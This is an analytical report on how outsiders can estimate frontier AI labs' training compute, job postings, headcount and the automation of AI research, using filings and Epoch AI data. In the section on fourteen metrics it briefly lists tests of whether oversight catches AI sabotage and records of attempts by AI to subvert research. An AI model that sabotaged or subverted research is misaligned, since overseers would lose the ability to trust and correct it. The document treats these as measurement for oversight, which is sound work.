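They assumed a utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for pre-training. Reinforcement learning is less efficient because the model spends much of the time generating answers. They assumed 5 to 20 percent for it in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix, so they had no firm figure.

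Final training runs accounted for about 12 percent of research compute spending at Z.ai and about 23 percent at MiniMax, compared with 10 percent at OpenAI in 2024. The Z.ai and MiniMax figures come from comparing each company's spending over a year with the models it released over a year that began one quarter later, since a lab pays for a model months before releasing it. Z.ai spent only $216 million on research compute and MiniMax $141 million, so the share was small even at companies much smaller than OpenAI.

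The difference between 12 and 23 percent may not mean much. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounted for about 40 percent of MiniMax's training compute, and Denain and Wu could only estimate its cost at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share fell to about 12 percent, but this is too low because they could not also remove the research behind those models. All the shares are also shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations.

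An outsider who assumed that a lab used all its research compute for its next model would therefore overestimate the training run by a factor of four to ten. Chip counts can mislead in the same way. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train frontier models, but the largest run it disclosed the following year used 32,000. That run was for Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta never released.

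The share can also change without anyone outside noticing. If a lab raised it from 10 to 40 percent, its training runs could be four times as large without any new chips. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs grow by a factor of four to five each year, so this change would equal nearly a year of normal growth.

### An example: Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026

Until Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026, outsiders relied on leaks to estimate its spending. Epoch AI researcher Josh You (2026) notes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

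The calculation starts with the hourly price of one H100-equivalent. Denain and Wu used $1.50 to $3.00, which is a reasonable range here. In August 2025, three-year contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60, according to a survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Epoch AI cites, and prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. Short-term compute costs much more. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for chips equal to about 280,000 H100s, or $4.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent. Anthropic said that $5.0 billion of its third-quarter costs were for short-term compute (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If that half of its spending bought compute at $4.50 an hour and the other half at $2.25, its average price was $3.00.

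The share that went to research, as opposed to running models for customers, was about 60 percent in 2025, or $4.1 billion out of $6.8 billion, by Epoch AI's breakdown. It may have fallen since, because Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter alone was almost four times its revenue for all of 2025. The table's low value of 30 percent is a guess. For final training runs, the table uses the range that Denain and Wu found at other companies, because nobody has published a figure for Anthropic. It also allows for the largest run having taken only 40 percent of the training compute, as Hailuo 02 did at MiniMax.

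| Step | Low estimate | High estimate | Observed or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in the quarter | $10 billion | $10 billion | Observed |
| Price per H100-equivalent hour | $3.00 | $1.50 | Assumed from other contracts |
| H100-equivalent hours | 3.3 billion | 6.7 billion | Calculated |
| Average capacity over the quarter | 1.5 million | 3.0 million | Calculated |
| Share for research | 30% | 60% | Guess; 2025 figure |
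| Share of research for final runs | 10% | 23% | Assumed from other companies |
| Hours for final runs | 100 million | 920 million | Calculated |
| Utilisation | 15% | 35% | Assumed |
| Operations in final runs (16-bit) | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | Calculated |
| Largest run's share | 40% | 100% | Assumed |
| Operations in the largest run | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | Calculated |

The capacity figures look about right. Epoch AI estimated 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Adding about 200,000 at Project Rainier and 280,000 rented from SpaceX at Colossus 1, its older site, brings the total to nearly 1.7 million. Anthropic also had other new capacity, so the low figure of 1.5 million is probably too low.

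By the last row, the high estimate is more than 50 times the low one. If the largest training runs grow four to five times a year, that gap equals two and a half to three years of growth. It exaggerates the uncertainty, because the five assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and the ranges equally reliable, the combined range spans a factor of about six, from roughly 6 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁶ operations. That is still more than a year of growth, which is too wide a range to show whether Anthropic's unreleased model is three or nine months ahead of its public one.

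The result also covers only one quarter's spending, so a run that drew on two quarters could be twice as large. Epoch AI has little data on the size of closed models' training runs since early 2025, so outsiders can't check how closely recent capability has followed compute.

The arithmetic is more useful for setting an upper limit on the size of a training run. If Anthropic had bought all its compute at the low price and used every chip for one training run all quarter, at 35 percent utilisation, it would have performed about 8 × 10²⁷ operations, or perhaps twice that with 8-bit arithmetic. A forecaster could therefore safely dismiss a rumour that the company had completed a run of 10²⁹ operations that quarter.

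### Why capital expenditure is a blunt proxy

Capital spending figures are easy to get and fairly easy to predict. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud companies would spend a combined $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and they spent $156.1 billion. But even a precise total does little to narrow the estimate for any one lab.

Much of the equipment belongs to cloud companies that use it for other things. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five labs in the table above probably used less than half between them. The rest ran advertising systems, smaller companies' models and much else. The user of the chips can also change while the owner stays the same. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, which SpaceX had built for its own lab. More than 220,000 chips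 changed users without moving, and nobody could have seen the change in satellite images or in SpaceX's capital spending.

Some of the money pays for computing that does not exist yet. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that cloud companies' budgets include data centre leases and power contracts for future capacity, as well as upkeep of existing systems. AI labs commit money even further ahead. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity.

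Anthropic's filing of 2 November 2026 put its total purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. This total is a poor guide to what the company can do now, because its spending in the third quarter was only about 1 percent of that amount. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. That is less than twice the third quarter's annual rate of about $40 billion, which suggests fast growth, but far less than the total might imply. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total is subject to conditions or termination rights, so not all of it is certain.

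Spending can also rise faster than computing capacity. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic's compute bill was $5.6 billion in the second quarter, which means it grew by about three-quarters by the third. The number of chips probably grew by less, because half of the third-quarter bill went on expensive short-term contracts.

Companies also buy compute because they expect to sell more, whether or not they expect a breakthrough. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent between the second and third quarters, and it needed chips to serve its customers. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, has said this is hard to plan because small changes in weekly or monthly growth lead to very different needs one or two years later (24/7 Wall St., 2026). A large order may therefore be insurance against a shortage. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes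 clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out the opposite risk, that customers can leave while the company still has to pay.

Some spending plans far exceed current sales. In November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI found nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan, much of it lent before revenue rose sharply in 2026. The company and its lenders evidently expected much higher sales. This is some evidence that they also expected better models, but they could have made the same bet if they expected only that more businesses would adopt models about as good as the existing ones.

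### Better algorithms

Knowing exactly which chips a lab has doesn't reveal its methods. A lab that discovers a better way to train can get a more capable model from the same number of operations, without using more electricity. The ranking of labs suggests that such differences in methods matter. DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that DeepMind was behind both Anthropic and OpenAI in agentic coding, where a model writes and runs software largely on its own. Better methods at those labs may explain this, or DeepMind may have had other priorities.

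Defenders of input-based estimates can reply that labs need compute to find good methods, because they test ideas by running experiments. Total research compute is therefore a rough measure of a lab's ability both to improve its algorithms and to train large models. Labs with less compute can copy ideas from papers, from former employees of other labs and from the behaviour of released models. But Epoch AI notes that richer labs can also copy from poorer ones, and that MiniMax and Z.ai still had to pay for their own experiments. A small lab is unlikely to stay ahead for long through clever methods alone.

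This reply is more convincing for the whole field over several years than for one lab in one month. If methods improve at a steady rate, a forecaster who extends the past relationship between compute and capability has already included the improvement, but the estimate will be too low if the rate rises. In its November filing, Anthropic warned investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Outsiders might see a hint of such an acceleration in research budgets, if spending on compute grows faster than spending on salaries, but they would not see it by counting chips.

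## What do job postings and headcount reveal?

AI labs usually have to advertise for researchers, and their job postings must describe the work well enough to attract people with the right skills. As a result, the postings sometimes reveal plans the company has not announced. Outsiders also watch hiring for signs of AI R&D automation, on the theory that a lab needs fewer people if its models can do research.

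### Open roles at American labs

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examines the jobs that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI (now SpaceXAI) were advertising in early March 2026. The largest category at both OpenAI and Anthropic was go-to-market, meaning sales and the work that supports it. Over the previous year, its share of open roles had grown from 17 to 31 percent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. Much of that growth came from technical roles that help customers put AI to use, which rose from 5 to 11 percent of open roles at Anthropic and from 11 to 17 percent at OpenAI. Research made up only 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI.

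The research share of a lab's job postings can fall even when the lab is seeking as many researchers as before. If a lab advertises 60 research jobs out of 300 and then adds 200 sales jobs, the research share drops from 20 to 12 percent. The share also depends on who sells the lab's products. DeepMind needs few salespeople because Google sells its models, and a newsletter article, *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, put research at 36 percent of DeepMind's open roles and sales at 6 percent.

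Denain and Hutcheson learned more about new products from individual postings. OpenAI had 15 open roles for a consumer device. One was for an engineer to build the imaging system of a battery-powered portable product, another for a researcher to run AI models on the device itself, and a third mentioned custom chips. Together they suggested a portable device with a camera and its own AI chip. Two jobs in Singapore suggested that OpenAI was preparing to manufacture it. DeepMind's nine robotics roles suggested that it was working on a humanoid robot with dexterous hands.

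The postings also showed how the labs get their computing power. OpenAI had 21 open roles in chip development, about 3 percent of its total, while Anthropic had none. Anthropic was looking instead for engineers to oversee data centres that other firms design and build, and for lawyers to negotiate the contracts.

### Chinese postings and Nvidia chips

Wu, Denain and Ho's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (June 2026) applied the same approach to DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. One aim was to find out whether these companies still depended on Nvidia. In one posting, ByteDance sought someone to use CUDA and TensorRT-LLM, two software tools for Nvidia chips, to speed up the system that runs its main language models. This is nearly conclusive evidence that ByteDance was running models on Nvidia chips. In another, it gave priority to applicants who knew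 the Chinese chip lines Ascend and Cambricon. Z.ai told applicants that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Chinese chips.

But the postings could not show how many chips of each kind a company had or how close it was to managing without Nvidia. Wu and colleagues guess that Chinese labs often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. GLM-Image has 16 billion parameters, which they think is 10 to 100 times fewer than the labs' largest models have. They also found nothing in the postings about renting compute abroad, which is a way around American export controls. Companies that do this have good reason not to advertise it, so the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

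Some of these inferences can be checked against company accounts. Most of Z.ai's go-to-market postings were for selling to businesses, while most of MiniMax's were for marketing. In 2025, Z.ai earned 73.7 percent of its revenue by running models on its customers' own systems, and MiniMax earned about 70 percent from consumer products. MiniMax was also hiring in San Francisco, London and many other cities abroad, and it earned 73 percent of its revenue abroad, compared with 9.8 percent for Z.ai. The match is encouraging, but the researchers knew the revenue figures when they interpreted the postings, so it was not a blind test.

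### What a posting is good evidence for

Postings are most useful for detecting new projects. A company with no plans for a camera has almost no reason to advertise for a camera software engineer, so such a posting is strong evidence that it plans one. Changes to existing products are harder to detect. Denain and Hutcheson often could not tell whether a job involved expanding an old feature or building a new one.

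Postings are weaker evidence of a company's priorities, partly because the numbers depend on how the analyst sorts the jobs. *Three AI Labs*, which used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to sort them, put sales at about 40 percent of open roles at both Anthropic and OpenAI, well above the March figures. It found only seven research postings at OpenAI, whereas Denain and Hutcheson's percentages imply about 50. It suggested that OpenAI's research teams might be full or might be hiring privately, but favoured the explanation that OpenAI had largely finished its research phase and was turning to products. That explanation was probably wrong, since OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

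Comparing figures from different studies can also create a false trend. *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, a May 2026 survey of 25 labs, counted 60 hardware and chip roles at OpenAI, or 9 percent of the total. The 3 percent figure from March covered only chip development, so the two figures don't show that OpenAI tripled its chip effort in two months. Adding the consumer device and robotics roles brings the March count to 43, so most of the difference may come from how the roles were categorized.

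Job postings are poor evidence of how capable a lab's models are. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic was advertising for experts in catastrophic harms, with pay in the mid to upper $200,000s. Anthropic says it regularly hires such experts to test its models before release. It would probably have placed the same advertisements whether an unreleased model had become dangerous or was only slightly better than the last one, so the likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is close to 1.

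### Problems with counting jobs

Trackers disagree even about how many jobs a company is advertising. The May survey's percentages imply about 670 at OpenAI. Rocketlist's *The AI Hiring Index* (2026) listed 952 in July, and FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* counted 749 on 21 August. These differences are more likely to come from counting methods, such as how each tracker counts one job offered in several cities, than from a hiring surge followed by a sharp cut.

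An analyst can avoid this problem by following one source over time. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings, which was current to 25 November 2026. With daily records, the analyst can date the first posting for a new project and separate new jobs from old ones.

The age of a posting matters because some stay up for years. FirstIn found that OpenAI had been advertising for a researcher in robustness and safety training for 3.2 years and for an alignment researcher for two years. OpenAI may have hired many people through these postings or none. Denain and Hutcheson similarly note that a typical "Research Engineer" listing might lead to one hire, ten or none. Some employers also advertise jobs they have no immediate plan to fill. Bernard's *Tech Workers Stung by Job Listings That Aren't Real* describes an advertising agency that told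 an applicant to check back in two weeks, and then in the summer.

Sales hiring can grow for ordinary business reasons. Anthropic's revenue was rising quickly, and its new customers needed help. OpenAI was preparing to list its shares, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in December that the company wanted staff to focus on short-term revenue. It is less clear whether sales hiring also shows what a lab believes about future AI.

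Job postings measure demand for workers, so analysts need other data to estimate a company's headcount. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses American postings from January 2010 to February 2026 to estimate demand for AI developers, and estimates the size of the workforce separately. To estimate a single lab's headcount, outsiders rely on press reports, LinkedIn profiles and market-research firms, whose totals are often higher than those in the press.

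### If AI can do research, should hiring fall?

Labs were growing fast long before their models could do much research. Pasricha, in *Pro Weekly*, reported that in 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770. So growth since then doesn't show that AI has failed to automate research. Labs might have hired faster without AI, or AI might have caused some of the growth.

Economists use the O-ring model to explain how automation could increase hiring. The model is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies it to jobs whose tasks are complements, meaning that doing one task well makes it more valuable to do the others well. In the paper's model, a worker's output is the quality of every task multiplied together.

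The article *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* sets out the arithmetic. A worker divides h hours equally among n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it. If AI takes over k of the tasks and does each with quality θ, the worker can spend more time on the rest, and output becomes:

output = θᵏ × (a × h / (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week on four tasks: choosing experiments, writing code, running the experiments and analysing the results. Ten hours on a task gives a quality of 1, and AI also achieves a quality of 1 on any task it takes over.

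| Tasks done by AI | Researcher's hours on each remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 13.3 | 1.33 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | None | None | 1, without a researcher |

When AI does two of the four tasks, the researcher has twice as long for each of the other two, and output quadruples. If AI did each of its tasks only half as well as the researcher had, output would be the same as before. When AI can do all four tasks, the researcher is still useful at first, because a researcher working with AI produces four times as much as one AI system alone. But four copies of the AI would produce just as much, so the lab can do without the researcher once the three extra copies cost less than the researcher's salary.

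Higher output per researcher tends to raise pay, but its effect on headcount depends on how much research the lab wants. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, and AI takes over enough of their tasks to quadruple each person's output. The lab could then do the same amount of research with 25 people, but would need 150 to do six times as much. Labs competing for the lead probably do want much more research, but a shortage of chips for experiments could limit how much they can do.

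Headcount could therefore keep rising until AI can do the last task in a job and then fall quickly, so an outsider watching headcount would get little warning. The same article points out that a company gains most from automating that last task, because only then can it save the whole salary.

A company can use AI heavily and keep hiring. In August 2026, when OpenAI's researchers were relying heavily on agents, FirstIn still found hundreds of open roles at the company. Many of these were outside research, so they don't show whether AI increased or reduced OpenAI's need for researchers.

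AI may take over the last human task sooner than the O-ring model suggests. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps and finds that a company may do best to give AI a whole chain of them, including some that people do better. A lab whose AI writes, runs and analyses experiments might let it choose the next one too, if waiting for a researcher would set the work back more than a slightly worse choice would. Data on existing automation fit this model, because AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the steps next to it.

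### Data that could separate the explanations

The number of researchers is about as likely to rise if AI does most of the research as if it does very little, so the total alone is weak evidence of how much AI does. Chan and colleagues propose counting researchers by team and seniority, excluding product and business staff, as one measure of automation. They warn that funding, the labour market or a change of strategy can also affect these numbers.

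Seniority may be the most useful of these details. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that automating a task can eliminate the less expert job that included it while preserving the top job. At a lab, AI might replace the junior researchers who run experiments while senior researchers keep choosing which ones to run. The table gives rough expectations for a lab that wants much more research as research gets cheaper.

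| What to measure | If AI does little of the research | If AI does most tasks but still needs people | If AI can do nearly all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior research hiring | Grows with the lab | Falls relative to senior hiring | Stops |
| Number of researchers | Grows with funding | Holds steady or rises | Falls while compute keeps growing |
| Researchers per project | Changes little | Falls | Falls close to zero |
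| Research share of technical staff | Changes little | Could go either way | Falls sharply |

AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations in June and found that only 6 percent suited people early in their careers. The share at Anthropic was similar. These low shares could mean that AI is replacing junior staff, but small organisations may always have preferred experienced people, and a single snapshot can't show whether the share has fallen.

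International comparisons have the same weakness. Wu and colleagues found that technical jobs at American labs required an average of 5.5 years' experience, compared with 1.6 at Chinese ones. The Chinese average was still only 3.4 among postings that gave a figure. The Chinese government encourages companies to recruit on university campuses, which explains at least part of the gap. It would be more informative to follow one lab for several years and see whether it stopped hiring juniors soon after its staff got a stronger model.

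### Departures

Employees know more about a lab's unreleased models than outsiders do, so their decisions to stay or leave may be evidence of what those models can do. *#2 AI Labs* quotes figures from the investment firm SignalFire's 2025 report on technology workers. Anthropic kept 80 percent of its employees to the end of their second year, DeepMind 78 percent and OpenAI 67 percent. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 for moves from DeepMind to Anthropic.

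A forecaster who expected Anthropic to do well because of this would have been right about its revenue in 2026. But engineers also move for pay, for shares that may rise in value, or because they prefer a company's approach to safety. Two-year retention is also slow to reflect changes, since a figure published in 2025 describes people hired in 2023 or earlier.

Individual moves are more recent but harder to interpret. Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*, lists senior people who joined OpenAI in the first half of the year, including ServiceNow's head of marketing, the head of Google Cloud's partner programmes and a researcher who had led Meta's Superintelligence Labs. The commercial hires fit the growth in sales postings but add little evidence, because both come from the same push to sell to businesses. The researcher might have left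 Meta because its models were falling behind, or for a better offer. If several people left one research team within a few weeks and gave up valuable shares to do so, that would be stronger evidence of a problem there.

### Human data labelling

Labs also pay people to write training examples and grade models' answers. Demand for this work may show how much models still need to learn from people, but most of the people who do it do not appear in a lab's headcount. In March 2026, xAI had 27 open roles for such work, while OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which tend to use outside companies, had no dedicated labelling roles. Anthropic's *Data Operations Manager* posting, for example, includes managing vendor relationships.

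Labs are also trying to reduce their need for human feedback. Denain and Hutcheson found that OpenAI was hiring researchers to develop reinforcement learning with simulators, AI-generated feedback, and self-play, in which a model learns by competing against itself. The postings are good evidence that OpenAI was working on these methods, but they reveal little about whether the methods worked.

If models could set their own tasks and grade their own answers, labs would need fewer expert labellers. A forecaster could watch for this at the companies that supply these labellers. A drop in expert work at one supplier might mean only that it had lost a customer, so a drop at several unrelated suppliers at once would be more convincing. Cuts to less skilled work are weaker evidence, because labs may be replacing generalists with specialists as their models improve. A lab running short of money might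 cut both kinds of work.

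## How can outsiders tell how much AI research is done by AI?

Hiring is a poor guide to how much AI research is automated, partly because a lab may want more researchers when AI makes each of them more productive. Data on how researchers use AI is more direct, and OpenAI published some in September 2026. Other evidence comes from company statements, staff surveys and experiments. These sources suggest very different levels of automation, mainly because they measure different things.

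### Tasks, researchers and models

"AI R&D automation" can refer to the share of research tasks that AI performs, how much faster researchers work, or how much faster models improve. Forecasters care most about the last, but the share of tasks is easier to measure and can be large even when models improve only slightly faster.

Suppose a research project has ten tasks and takes 100 hours. Eight of the tasks, such as writing code and plotting results, take 50 hours in total. Choosing what to test takes a researcher 10 hours, and running the experiment on the lab's chips takes 40. AI takes over those eight tasks and does them ten times as fast.

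| | Before | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI performs | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% automated |
| Time spent on everything except running the experiment | 60 hours | 15 hours | 4 times as fast |
| Time for the whole project | 100 hours | 55 hours | 1.8 times as fast |
| Improvement in models per year | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 times as fast |

The last row assumes that half of the improvement in models comes from research and half from larger training runs, and that AI speeds up only the research. Even if AI did its eight tasks instantly, the project would still take 50 hours. The lab could get more done by starting a second project while the first experiment ran, but only if it had chips for both.

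A small increase in AI's share of tasks can also save a lot of time. Suppose the 40 hours were spent on a senior researcher's checks instead of on chips, and AI then learned to do those checks ten times as fast. The project would shrink from 55 hours to 19, though AI's share of the tasks would rise only from 80 to 90 percent. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last task that depends on people could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the measurements.

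### Fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI R&D automation and its effects. Several of them concern how well people can supervise AI research, because a lab that automates quickly may lose track of what its models are doing.

| How to collect the data | Metrics | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Many test results, though companies may leave out weak ones |
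| Surveys | Staff views on productivity; AI's part in major decisions | Whatever companies publish |
| Records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work; attempts by AI to subvert research | Occasional disclosures |
| Company records | Researcher headcount and performance; division of compute; compute's share of research spending; lists of what AI may do without approval | Rough estimates of the first three |

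Many of these metrics lag because they measure automation that has already happened, and outsiders who rely on company accounts also have to wait for those accounts. AI's scores on research tasks may give earlier warning, but it is hard to tell from them how much a model will help with real research.

### Compute's share of research spending

As AI takes over work from people, a lab should spend relatively more on compute and less on salaries. Chan and colleagues therefore propose tracking the capital share:

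capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. If research staff and other research costs added $1 billion, a figure chosen only for illustration, the capital share of total R&D spending was 5 ÷ 6, or 83 percent. If those costs were $2 billion, the share was 71 percent.

If the lab doubled its spending on compute and kept the same staff, the capital share would rise from 83 to 91 percent. The extra compute might be running agents that do researchers' work, or it might be paying for a larger training run. If chip prices rose instead, and the same compute cost 30 percent more, the share would rise from 83 to 87 percent with no change in how the lab worked.

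Compute's share also has little room to rise. Epoch AI found in February 2026 that compute already made up most of AI companies' expenses. When the share is high, changes are easier to see in the ratio of compute to other research costs. In the example, the ratio doubles from 5 to 10 while the share rises by only eight points.

To tell whether compute is going to agents or to training runs, an analyst needs to know how the lab divides it. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing the compute a lab uses to run models for its own staff with what it uses to run them for customers. Both will grow as the company grows, but if internal use grows faster, automation is a likely reason. Published figures are seldom detailed enough for this comparison. Epoch AI collected press reports on OpenAI's 2024 spending, which listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models and $1 billion for research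 compute spread over several years. None of these categories separates out the compute that staff used for their own work.

### OpenAI's figures for its own researchers

OpenAI reported on 6 September 2026 that its median researcher used more than $600 of coding-agent output a day. At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000. Over a working year, $600 a day comes to about $150,000. OpenAI valued this usage at the API prices that outside developers pay, so its own cost was presumably lower.

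OpenAI calculated its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday by adding up the hours its research organisation's agents ran and dividing by eight, so agents ran for about 25 hours per human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. The 3.1 figure does not mean that AI did three-quarters of the research, because running time doesn't measure how much work gets done. An agent may finish a day's work in ten minutes, or run all night and fail.

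"Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The figures cover most, but not all, use of coding agents. OpenAI said that agents were speeding up research meaningfully, but it did not estimate how much faster its models were improving, which is the quantity that matters most to forecasters.

The post also includes evidence that is closer to actual results. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, so the true success rate could be lower. Researchers also asked colleagues for technical help less often. The number of posts in one of the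 main support channels fell, and one team stopped holding its help sessions.

The spending figures allow a rough estimate of internal use. The median alone is a poor guide because a few people use so much. At least 10 percent of researchers used $7,000 a day and another 40 percent used at least $600, so the average was at least $940. If usage followed a lognormal distribution, a skewed pattern common in incomes, the average would be about $3,800. For a research organisation of 1,000 people, these averages imply between $235 million and $950 million a year at API prices. If customers bought $20 billion of usage a year at the same prices, internal use would equal 1 to 5 percent of customer use. The 1,000 people and the $20 billion are round numbers for illustration.

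A ratio that kept rising would be good evidence of automation, but a falling one would be harder to interpret, because a popular new product could lower it even as researchers continued to hand more work to AI.

### What the agents were doing

OpenAI used a list of tasks from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) to see which parts of research the agents were helping with. Economists study automation using O*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the American economy, but its descriptions are too broad for AI research. For example, one task it lists for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software.

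Epoch AI instead divided a lab's research into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It listed more than 60 tasks across these categories, such as watching a training run for problems, and rated each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. The ratings are subjective, and Epoch AI presented the list as a first attempt.

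OpenAI sorted its agents' output by these categories and found that every kind of use had grown between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. Technical help and the monitoring of runs then grew notably, while high-level planning remained a very small share. This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities. But OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Writing a program takes far more tokens than stating a decision, so the token count might hardly have changed even if AI had begun to choose which experiments to run.

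A list like this also doesn't show what percentage of research AI does. If AI led 45 of 60 tasks, that would be 75 percent of the tasks, but they might have taken up only a third of researchers' time. Epoch AI adds that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, and a list of human tasks would miss that work.

### The steep rise in late July

Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. It used breakpoint fits, which allow the growth rate to change at certain dates. Willison's rough readings of OpenAI's chart are consistent with this. Median spending rose from about $50 a day in April to $600 in August, or about three and a half doublings in a little over four months. The pace can't last long, because another year of monthly doubling would bring the median researcher's spending to about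 $2.5 million a day.

Spending levelled off at $150 to $165 in June and early July, then climbed steeply from late July. Willison guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra, which would explain the sudden rise. OpenAI was certainly running experiments on Astra-class models by then. But spending kept climbing after 7 August, when OpenAI restricted Astra to research environments with higher security. This is slight evidence against the guess, though the restriction may not have covered everyday coding.

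Researchers may instead have started running more agents at once, which was already common at OpenAI before the rise. Vaughan (2026), summarising a paper by the company, reports that 28.6 percent of OpenAI's workers ran five or more agents at once in the week ending 11 June. The agents of a worker at the 99th percentile ran for a combined 71 hours a day, 88 percent more than in early April. Researchers may also have changed their habits for other reasons. For example, after OpenAI paused some of its training on 20 July, they may have used agents to rebuild their experiments under the new restrictions.

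The steepness may also come partly from using a median. Suppose light users spend $150 a day and heavy users $700, and light users become heavy users at a constant rate. The median stays at $150 until half of the people are heavy users, then jumps to $700, even though total spending grows steadily.

| Explanation | Data that would support it |
|---|---|
| Access to a stronger model | Most of the new spending is on one model, and it starts on the day staff got access |
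| More agents at once | Agents per researcher rise as fast as spending, on the same models as before |
| New habits | The rise spreads from team to team, with new kinds of tasks |
| A more expensive model | Spending rises much faster than the number of tokens |
| An effect of the median | Average spending shows no sudden rise |

Several of these explanations could be true together. For example, a stronger model gives researchers a reason to run more agents. The date staff first used Astra would be the most useful single fact. Willison's guess would be wrong if they got it in June or late August, and much more likely if they got it in the last week of July. Even then, only a breakdown by model could show how much of the rise Astra caused.

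### Surveys and measured speed-ups

Researchers are bad at estimating how much time AI saves them. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent, according to METR's February 2026 update. Bachel and Malina note in *Nobody Will Work Without AI Now. Nobody Can Estimate Anything Either* that the developers thought afterwards AI had made them 20 percent faster.

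The tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19 percent figure is a poor guide to today's models. METR tried to repeat the trial in late 2025, but it had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. Among developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took about 18 percent less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thought that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much.

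Because trials are so difficult, surveys have become more important. In a May 2026 survey, METR asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question.

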